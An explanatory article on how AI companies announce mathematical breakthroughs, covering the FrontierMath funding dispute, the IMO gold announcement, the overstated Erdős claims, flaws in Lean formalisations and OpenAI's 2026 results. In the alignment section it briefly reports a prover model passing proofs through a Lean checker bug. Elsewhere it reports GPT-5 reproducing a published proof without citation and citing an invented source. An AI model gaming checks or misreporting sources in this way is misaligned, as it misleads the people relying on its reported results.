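# How AI companies announce mathematical and scientific breakthroughs, and what mishandled announcements do to trust, policy and the case for alignment research

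## What a capability announcement claims, and how outsiders can check it

A capability announcement is a company's public claim that its AI system has achieved something, such as a proof, a discovery or a test score. Most of the prominent ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2025 their announcements have moved from exam-style tests to research. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps.

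Companies usually announce breakthroughs in a blog post or on social media, often before outsiders can see the model, the method or the number of failed attempts. Most of the mathematical results are real. The disputes are about whether anyone had the result before, who deserves credit, and what the company left out. An announcement normally contains several claims, and good evidence for one may not support the others, so the disputes are hard to follow for a reader who treats the announcement as a single claim.

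### Six claims in one headline

The 1946 problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n, and is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Someone who reads that AI has solved an 80-year-old problem may well come away believing six things: that the result is correct, that it is new, that it matters, that the AI did it unaided, that it was cheap, and that a system able to do this has great general ability.

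Outsiders can check that a result is correct by verifying the argument, by hand or by machine, but to check that it is new they have to search the literature. The word "open" on a list of problems is only weak evidence that nobody has solved one. The usual list of Erdős's problems is a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke reported published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. In January 2026 an OpenAI model proved a batch of Erdős problems. According to Liu, one of them, number 397 on the site, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

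Specialists have to judge whether a result matters, and they can find it less important than the headline suggests. The Jacobian counterexample works in three dimensions and above, while experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. Bloom has said that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and were solved with small changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three, including the unit-distance problem, solved in May 2026, which had been the subject of numerous papers.

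To check a claim that an AI worked unaided, outsiders need a record of who chose the problem, wrote the prompts, picked the promising attempts and wrote up the answer. In the unit-distance case, the Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* reports that human mathematicians had to clean up the model's output before others could easily read it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) offers a scale of autonomy from 0, an ordinary computing tool, to 5, a system that finds important problems and pursues them with no human in the discovery process. Proving a conjecture that someone supplies is one bounded task. On a strict reading, it counts as level 1, however hard the conjecture, because the scale measures human intervention rather than difficulty.

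To support a claim that a result was cheap to produce, a company needs to report what both the failed and successful attempts cost, along with the hours people spent on the work. A claim of general ability needs results on many kinds of task, chosen before anyone knows the outcome. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, objects to publicity that treats particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a commercial product's general reasoning.

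In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, expresses capability claims as a sentence with blanks: some AI tools can, at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, do *some* research tasks in *some* fields, with *some* success rate and at *some* level of quality. The exercise is meant to make people state which version of the sentence they are defending, not to dismiss the tools, which Tao uses himself. Announcements tend to fill in only one or two of the blanks.

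### Readers, referees, laboratories and outside tests

The oldest check is to have experts read the proof. Before the May announcement, OpenAI sent its argument privately to independent mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a companion paper that verified and explained it. Experts can catch errors and judge whether the idea is new and whether the result matters. But the company picks the readers, and few people are qualified to read any given proof.

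In peer review, a journal's editor picks the reviewers, who assess credit and clarity as well as correctness, often over many months. Tao argues that a proof can be correct without anyone understanding it, and that mathematicians can understand it without having absorbed it into their field. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even after a computer has verified it. This is a stricter standard than most announcements aim to meet. But it applies to contributions to mathematics, and a company that only wants to show what its model can do may reasonably answer that correctness is enough.

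Outsiders check a result in biology or chemistry by replicating it, since there is no proof they can read. A second laboratory makes the molecule from the published description, repeats the measurement and compares the results. It needs the sequence or recipe, the protocol and the raw data, and the work takes substantial time and money. Replication can confirm the finding, but it doesn't show how much of the work the AI did.

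Outsiders can also run the test themselves. First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, collects research problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never posted online. For its second batch, in 2026, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), which argues for total opposition to AI in the field, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded the project that graded them, and that some of the money went into research grants for the referees. That is a fair worry about appearances, but the organisers published the problems, the solutions and the referee reports, so a suspicious reader can regrade the work.

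### Lean, and a valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean is a programming language in which mathematical proofs can be written so that a computer can check every step. Translating a theorem and its proof into such a language is called formalisation. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, it makes no difference whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it.

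noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an explainer from a technology company, lists three things to look at before relying on that acceptance. The author may have added axioms of their own. They may have left a gap with the placeholder command `sorry`, which makes Lean take a step on trust. Software can detect both. The remaining question is whether the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it says the same thing as the original problem, and the kernel has no access to the original problem.

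A small invented example shows how much hangs on this. The Erdős–Straus conjecture holds that for every whole number n greater than 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. For n = 5, for instance, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Mathematicians still regarded the general statement as open in August 2026. Now suppose someone formalises it like this:

```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
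  ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
    4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

Line by line it looks like the conjecture, but ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another, so 4/5 and 1/2 are both 0. For every n from 5 upwards, choosing x = 2, y = 3, z = 4 turns the equation into 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. For n = 3 and n = 4 the left side is 1, and choosing 1, 2, 3 gives 1 + 0 + 0. Lean will accept this as a complete proof, with no extra axioms or gaps. A company could then truthfully announce a machine-checked proof of a theorem named `erdos_straus`, even though it had proved nothing about fractions. Making Lean calculate in the rational numbers fixes the statement, but it also restores the full difficulty of the problem.

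Slips of this type are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 statements counting different versions separately. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a machine could certify the defect, for example by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem was false. Defects can make a problem either impossible or trivial. According to the same paper, an AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until the suspiciously easy proof appeared.

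Software can help here too. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a method that caught 89.6% of the altered statements in its test set while wrongly flagging 3.0% of the sound ones. That is useful for sorting thousands of translations. For one headline theorem, a one-in-ten chance of missing an error is too high, so someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is still much less work than reading the proof, since the statement may take up a page where the proof runs to hundreds.

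### Internal models and missing success rates

The model behind the unit-distance result was internal, meaning that the company used it but had not released it, so outsiders could not test it. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, distinguishes three things people mean by reproducing a result: rebuilding the checked proof from its files, working out the argument again independently, and rerunning the process that found it. With an internal model, outsiders can do the first two but not the third. They can therefore still check correctness quite well, but they mostly have to take the company's word that the AI worked unaided, was cheap and has general ability.

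The most important figure outsiders lack is the success rate, the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. Suppose two companies each announce that their AI has solved ten open problems, but one tried ten and the other tried a thousand. Both announcements are true, and the two sets of proofs could be equally valid and equally good as mathematics. But the second set is much weaker evidence of what the AI can do, because that system solved only 1% of the problems it tried. A mathematician with a similar problem can expect the first system to solve it and the second to fail 99 times out of 100. If each attempt costs $300, a solution costs $300 with the first system and $30,000 with the second. The thousand problems probably also included a few that were easier than anyone had realised, so the ten successes may reflect the choice of problems as much as the AI's ability.

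Real figures show the same effect. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and Bloom runs the Erdős website. To supply the denominator, they fixed 68 open conjectures in advance and gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 per attempt and a Lean proof as the only accepted answer. An early, pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but Astra's run over all 68 cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. A press release that quoted only the two smaller figures would be accurate but would lead readers to underestimate the cost per solution by a factor of about forty. With further attempts and bigger budgets, Astra settled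 five conjectures in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

A denominator can also mislead if it counts the wrong things. Google DeepMind researchers screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and their AI addressed 13 of them. For eight of the 13, it had found an already published solution, so Jiang and colleagues warn against reading 13 out of 700 as a rate of proof. Companies are not required to disclose how many problems they attempted, though some do, as OpenAI did in October 2026 when it gave a count of about 4,000.

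### Alignment research and where its evidence comes from

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend, which is a separate problem from making them capable. Developers train a model in part by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its goals in line by line, and an output can score well without being what people wanted. For example, versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that could make it report success on a theorem the kernel had never checked, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three supposed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to that bug. The model need not have intended to cheat, because training of this kind rewards whatever the checker accepts, including proofs that exploit loopholes. In a mathematics benchmark, the result is a wrong score. Alignment researchers worry about the same problem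 in systems that write software or act for days without supervision, where people cannot check every step.

The public case for alignment research needs two premises: that present methods are unreliable, and that AI is becoming powerful enough for this to be dangerous soon. Outsiders can gather evidence on reliability by studying released models. They depend much more on the companies to judge the pace of progress, because the strongest systems are internal and company announcements are often the first sign of what those systems can do. Mathematical results matter a lot in this argument. Jacob Tsimerman, who has said repeatedly that AI will become robustly superhuman at mathematics, received the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced a leave from academia to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Weinreich disagrees with Tsimerman about nearly everything a mathematician should do next, yet also treats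 OpenAI's results of August 2026 as a sign that dangerous technology has arrived. If an announcement overstates what happened, some of the resulting alarm is unfounded, and when critics expose the overstatement, people may dismiss the well-founded alarm too.

### How announcements go wrong

The most obvious failure is a false claim, such as a proof with a gap or an experimental result that does not replicate. A company can also overstate novelty, which is less obvious, by presenting a published result as new or describing a special case as if it were the famous general problem. The people who set or grade a test may have an undisclosed tie to the company, which is different from openly disclosed funding. If the company omits the success rate, a rare success can look routine. It may also fail to credit people whose ideas the result depends on, a particular risk with language models, which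 often do not cite the published work they draw on. All of these problems are harder to catch when a company publicizes a result before releasing the paper, data or formal proof, and companies have commercial reasons to announce early.

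## FrontierMath, the Mathematical Olympiad and the Erdős problems: three disputed claims of 2025

Between December 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI made three mathematics announcements that drew public complaints, about a benchmark score, a school contest and a list of old problems. Similar complaints followed much bigger results in 2026.

### FrontierMath and the 25% score

The benchmark of 68 Erdős conjectures is a late offshoot of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in November 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which were new and unpublished so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each has a definite answer, often an enormous whole number, which a computer can check and a model can't realistically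 guess. At launch, the available models scored below 2%. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026), a mathematician who later wrote problems for a harder tier of the test, recalls the feeling at the time that the test would be safe for years and that machines would not get past 5%.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model it had not yet released. During the livestream Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that OpenAI was seeing scores of over 25% internally, with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The quotation comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers a question. Increasing it can mean letting the model reason for longer, or running it many times and taking the most common answer. Chen didn't say which method OpenAI had used,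 or how much it cost.

The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper on the benchmark, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the problems complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and followed instructions not to email the problems or type them into online editors, to stop the questions from leaking. OpenAI, which had just announced the record score, already had most of the questions and answers.

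Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in reply. The contract had barred Epoch from revealing who was paying, or that OpenAI had access to the data, until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was funding the work, without naming it, and had told others nothing. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and several readers asked for that in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it.

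Later that month, Epoch AI published a fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the statements and solutions to all of them except a planned hold-out set, kept back for independent testing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also qualified Besiroglu's account of the contract. The contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI, but not from telling contributors that some AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch itself was responsible for failing to warn all of them.

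Access to a test can matter even if nobody trains on the answers, because a company that holds the test can run it as often as it likes. Suppose its engineers build twenty versions of a model, each of which would solve 20% of such problems on average, and keep whichever scores best on a 300-problem test. If the scores vary independently, chance alone will typically move each one a couple of percentage points up or down. The best score will typically be about 24%, although that version is no better than the others. That effect is too small to explain a jump from 2% to 25%. Some commenters on the forum worried more that access to the test had helped the company's research. A lab that can score dozens of small experiments on a good test learns which ideas work, while a rival learns only a final score if Epoch tests its finished model once. One commenter thought that some contributors had joined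 to help the public see dangerous capabilities coming, and would not have chosen to speed those capabilities up.

OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI announced o3 only about six weeks after the benchmark's launch. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, also believed that the score was legitimate, but wrote on Reddit that Epoch had not verified it and could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about training by the time the article appeared.

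Epoch's account of the hold-out set was inconsistent. Besiroglu described the set as already existing, Glazer said that Epoch was still developing it, and in its formal statement, Epoch said that it was finalising 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, thought this made the set worthless, because OpenAI could hire mathematicians to solve the problems just as Epoch had. Romer is right that hiding the solutions would not stop a company determined to cheat, but it does guard against the more ordinary problem of solutions getting into the training data by accident. Romer also wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

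OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch published its own result, which was about 10%. It had used its general collection of private problems rather than the promised hold-out set, so this was not quite the test Glazer had described. If OpenAI's access to the problems had inflated the released model's score, though, the true figure would have been lower still. The two tests differed in several ways:

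| | OpenAI's figure, December 2024 | Epoch's figure, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Model | pre-release version of o3 | released version of o3 |
| Computing power | "aggressive" settings, amount undisclosed | what the released model used |
| Problems | apparently 180, from the November 2024 version | 290, from the February 2025 version |
| Score | over 25% | about 10% |

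Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better scaffold (the software around a model that lets it run code or check its work) or a different set of problems. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. Both figures could therefore be accurate. BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's published December results also included a lower score, in line with Epoch's. Chen, however, had given the audience the higher score. Someone who paid for o3 in April expecting it to solve a quarter of the problems would have been disappointed.

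The smaller o3-mini also scored lower in Epoch's own test, at 11% against the 32% OpenAI had reported. On its unrelated test of visual puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* concludes that readers should treat results from unpublished models with caution. Released models caught up slowly. As of September 2025 no model had reached 25% in Epoch's tests, with GPT-5 the closest at 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that the best single run a month later reached 29%. On that evidence, it took most of a year for Epoch to measure a score as high as Chen's, although the comparison is rough because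 the problem set had changed.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. Its public page for the benchmark, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it. The page also reports that in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Scores from before and after that date are results on different tests, so plotting them on one line without saying so would be a mistake.

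### A gold medal before the party

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, equivalent to a silver medal, and by the summer of 2025 several companies were hoping for gold.

OpenAI announced first. On 19 July 2025, its researcher Alexander Wei wrote that an experimental model had achieved "gold medal-level performance" under the same rules as the human contestants. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the announcement. The model had the usual two sessions, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. OpenAI arranged the grading itself. Three former Olympiad medallists marked each proof independently,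 and OpenAI settled the scores once all three agreed. Wei presented the result as a step up from earlier tests because the answers were multi-page proofs rather than numbers a computer could check against a key. OpenAI also said that the model was general-purpose and built without techniques specific to the Olympiad, but outsiders could not test that claim because the model was internal.

Google DeepMind announced its result the following Monday, 21 July. Its system had also scored 35, but the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded its work. These officials agree the contestants' marks and apply the same marking scheme to everyone. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said it was the first time an AI system had officially been graded at gold level.

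The difference in grading mattered because the lowest score that earned gold that year was 35, which a system that solves five problems reaches only with full marks on all five. If a coordinator had deducted a single point for a skipped step, OpenAI's gold would have become silver. Former medallists can judge well whether a proof is right, but the official scheme also sets how many points to deduct for a small omission. OpenAI published the proofs so mathematicians could read them, and critics objected to the procedure, not to any error in the proofs. Even official grading doesn't establish how many attempts a company made or how much computing power it used.

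Most of the anger was about timing. The contestants are teenagers who have worked for years to get there, and the organisers didn't want AI companies to take over the news. Accounts differ on what they had asked for. Harmonic, a smaller AI company that took part, said on 20 July that the Olympiad's board had asked it and the other participating companies to hold their results until 28 July (quoted in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, Ars Technica). Mikhail Samin wrote on LessWrong that he had heard the request was to wait a week after the closing ceremony. Hassabis described it more loosely, as a request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved.

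Samin also wrote that, according to one coordinator, the jury and coordinators generally found OpenAI's conduct "rude and inappropriate", and that OpenAI had made its announcement before the closing ceremony ended. The evidence suggests the announcement came after the ceremony. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the ceremony had finished by the time of the post, which he put at about 1 a.m. in California, or 6 p.m. in eastern Australia, where the contest took place. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a detailed account of both announcements, also places OpenAI's post after the ceremony and before the party.

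Brown described OpenAI's contact with the organisers twice. He first said that OpenAI had not been in touch with the Olympiad, except that he spoke to one organiser before posting, who asked the company to wait until the closing ceremony ended. In the second description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that a member of the Olympiad's board had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay. The two descriptions are consistent if they refer to the same conversation. They are also consistent with Harmonic's account, because OpenAI was not among the companies that had arranged to have their models tested with the Olympiad, and the board could have asked those companies to wait until 28 July while OpenAI heard only about the ceremony.

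So OpenAI probably did what it was asked. Whether that excuses it depends on what obligations a company has under an arrangement it never joined. Brown had spoken to only one person, shortly before posting, about an event that several competitors had entered by agreement. If he had asked more people, he would presumably have learned of the later date. But the organisers had no authority over a company that downloaded public problems and marked its own answers. Staying outside was clearly an advantage. OpenAI got the first headline, Google DeepMind brought its own announcement forward in response, and Harmonic, which kept to 28 July, received far less coverage than either. OpenAI had no error to correct, and the dispute faded.

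### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

The "open" label on Thomas Bloom's website was unreliable, though this was mostly not Bloom's fault. Erdős scattered his questions over more than a thousand papers, and the answers are scattered too. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of these changes only recorded proofs that were years old.

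In October 2025 researchers at OpenAI began using GPT-5 to search for such forgotten proofs. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts how the claim grew as they passed it along. An early post by Sébastien Bubeck was fairly modest. Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that all had been open for decades.

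Sellke's phrase accurately described an entry on a website, but Weil's was a false claim about the state of mathematics. The words "found solutions" made it easy to mistake one claim for the other, since a person can find a solution by working it out or by looking it up.

Bloom objected almost at once, calling the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" on the site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom didn't know about. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, mocked OpenAI for believing its own hype. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake.

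Some coverage then erred in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. That is unfair to the model and to Sellke, because GPT-5 had supplied references to other people's work and Weil described them as something else.

The search itself was a real achievement, as Sawhney and Sellke's chapter in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* shows. They gave GPT-5 each problem listed as open, as a link or a screenshot, and told it to look for a solution despite the label. At the end of October the site listed 685 problems as open, so the ten successes were between one and two per cent of the list. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case of the model inventing a reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

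A keyword search would have missed several of the papers. Problem 515 is to determine whether certain functions of a complex variable always have a path to infinity along which particular integrals stay finite. The solution follows from a 1984 paper on a broader class, subharmonic functions, but the paper mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. To see the connection, a reader has to know that the logarithm of the size of a function in Problem 515 is subharmonic, and then check that the paper's definition allows for the points where the function is zero. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a passing remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Most of the work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify it.

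In at least one case the model also had to add a small step of its own. Problem 750 concerns networks of points in which some pairs are joined. The question is, roughly, whether a network can need infinitely many colours to give joined points different colours, while every group of m points still contains nearly m/2 with no joins among them. GPT-5 found a partial result in a paper on a slightly different question. That paper shows how to pick at least (1 − ε)m of the m points, for a small number ε, and split them into two sides with no joins inside either side. The larger side must contain at least half of those points, or (1 − ε)m/2, which is what Erdős's question needs. The deduction is easy, but no search engine of the time would have made it.

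Sawhney and Sellke also produced one new proof, settling problem 848 by combining an idea from GPT-5 with earlier suggestions from people on Bloom's site. An announcement that GPT-5 had found ten existing proofs and helped with one new one would have been accurate, and would still have impressed mathematicians. Bloom and Terence Tao soon began posting failed AI searches on the site as well. A failed search is weak evidence that a problem is open, but it takes very little effort.

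*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* also describes a more troubling case, reported by the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. They asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, one of which cited an invented discussion on a website, it gave an elegant and correct proof of one half of the answer. The two researchers proved the other half themselves, then learned that Noga Alon had published the whole result nearly three years earlier and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. The model had apparently reproduced the proof without giving the source, although a fresh query to the stronger GPT-5 Pro later found the paper. Two experts had checked the proof and still believed it was new, whereas in the Weil affair everyone involved could see the references and only the description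 was wrong.

Amateurs made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted what they believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem that an AI had found on its own. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature. By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. People have since used the label "open" more carefully. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Greg Burnham describes the 68 problems in that benchmark as open "as of August 2026", so readers know when somebody last checked.

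### How the three disputes differed

In the FrontierMath case, OpenAI had an undisclosed interest in the test. At the Olympiad, the mathematics was sound, and people objected to who had marked it and when the company announced the result. The Erdős post falsely claimed novelty. It was the only plainly untrue claim of the three, but it did the least lasting damage to anyone's understanding because Bloom could refute it almost immediately from published papers. Chen's 25% may well have been accurate, but only the companies had the information, so outsiders waited about a month to learn that OpenAI held the problems and four months to learn how the released model scored.

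All of these scores are now badly out of date. According to Yang-Hui He, the best models went from near zero on FrontierMath's hardest tier in April 2025 to about 90% by the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the corrected version. AI has also moved well beyond tests with known answers, as with the unit-distance disproof of May 2026. In October, First Proof (2026) reported that the best of five systems had solved nine of ten research problems.

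## OpenAI's ten mathematical results of August 2026 and the missing citations

In October 2025 OpenAI described other people's proofs as discoveries by its model. By the middle of 2026 its models were producing proofs that were new, and critics began asking how much those proofs relied on earlier papers and whether OpenAI had acknowledged it. Mathematicians welcomed the first big result, in May. Ten more followed on 1 August. The proofs were correct, but within a week a mathematician had accused the company of research misconduct.

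### The unit-distance disproof of May 2026

Erdős's best arrangement of points was a square grid. The distance between two grid points is the square root of a² + b², where a and b are whole numbers, and some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For instance, 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. Each point well inside a large grid therefore has 16 others at distance √65, but only 4 at distance 1. If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, n points have close to 8n pairs at distance 1. Better choices than 65 give more pairs, but the gain grows extremely slowly with n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

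OpenAI's model found arrangements that do, and the company announced them on 20 May 2026. The nine outside mathematicians who checked the proof explain it in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, and number theorists know many richer number systems that behave similarly. The degree of a system is the number of coordinates needed to describe each member, which is 2 for the grid. The natural way to generalise Erdős's idea is to pick one richer system and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, shows that this gives essentially the same count as the grid for any system, so a mathematician who tried it would have seen little reason to go on.

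The model instead kept the numbers within a fixed size and let the degree grow. At degree 2f, this gives a set with at most A^f points and, up to a factor of 2, at least B^f pairs at distance 1, where A and B stay fixed as f grows. If B is larger than A, a set of n points built this way has at least about n^(log B / log A) such pairs. That exponent is above 1, so the conjecture is false. B exceeds A only if the number systems don't become too sparse as their degree rises. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build suitable sequences of number systems, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had more recently proved stronger results of the kind the argument needs.

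The exponent in the companion paper's worked example exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. According to noze, Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014 and published the details in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues also posted *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which OpenAI lists among the work its result inspired.

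OpenAI's Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory involved. Because the proof was short, he was soon satisfied that it was right. The nine then simplified it to a few pages. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. He was also relieved that the model had found a counterexample to the conjecture rather than a proof of it, which would probably have needed a major new idea.

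The nine disagreed about how far beyond human reach the result had been. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier and told them to look for one. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for one using number systems of bounded degree, and had failed. He had thought of letting the degree grow but found the prospect daunting, and he warned that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. Both points seem right to me insofar as they concern different things. Most people had been trying to prove the conjecture, so being told to disprove it would have been a large hint, but they would still have had to find the construction.

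Wood also objected that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. When a human author leaves out a paper, she wrote, readers assume that the author did not know it, but a model is in some sense familiar with the whole literature. She added that the result didn't show how often AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Gary Marcus also complained that outsiders didn't know how many prompts had failed. So in May, critics had already made the main complaints heard in August. But the nine experts named the earlier authors in the abstract of their companion paper, which OpenAI released with its announcement, so readers could see at once whose ideas the proof built on.

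### Ten results for $2,000

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a web page announcing results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The results included a new limit on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space, the first known group that is not "sofic", and a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes about operator algebras. Others concerned error-correcting codes, quantum games and a lattice problem related to cryptography.

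OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript of the same title and a Lean proof of each result. noze found no gaps or added axioms in the ten main Lean files, which OpenAI listed as "agent-reviewed". OpenAI also released *How the Ideas Came Together*, in which a model that had read the original reasoning describes how each proof developed. OpenAI did not publish that reasoning, so outsiders have only a tidied reconstruction. It also did not publish the prompts or any list of the problems Astra had failed to solve.

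OpenAI's page gives roughly $2,000 as the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", so the figure is for all ten together, or about $200 each on average. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, mistakenly took it to mean less than $2,000 for each problem. OpenAI calculated the figure at the rates it charged customers for Sol, a model it had already released, so it doesn't measure what the company spent on running Astra. It also excludes the cost of writing the manuscripts, translating the proofs into Lean, training the model and paying the staff.

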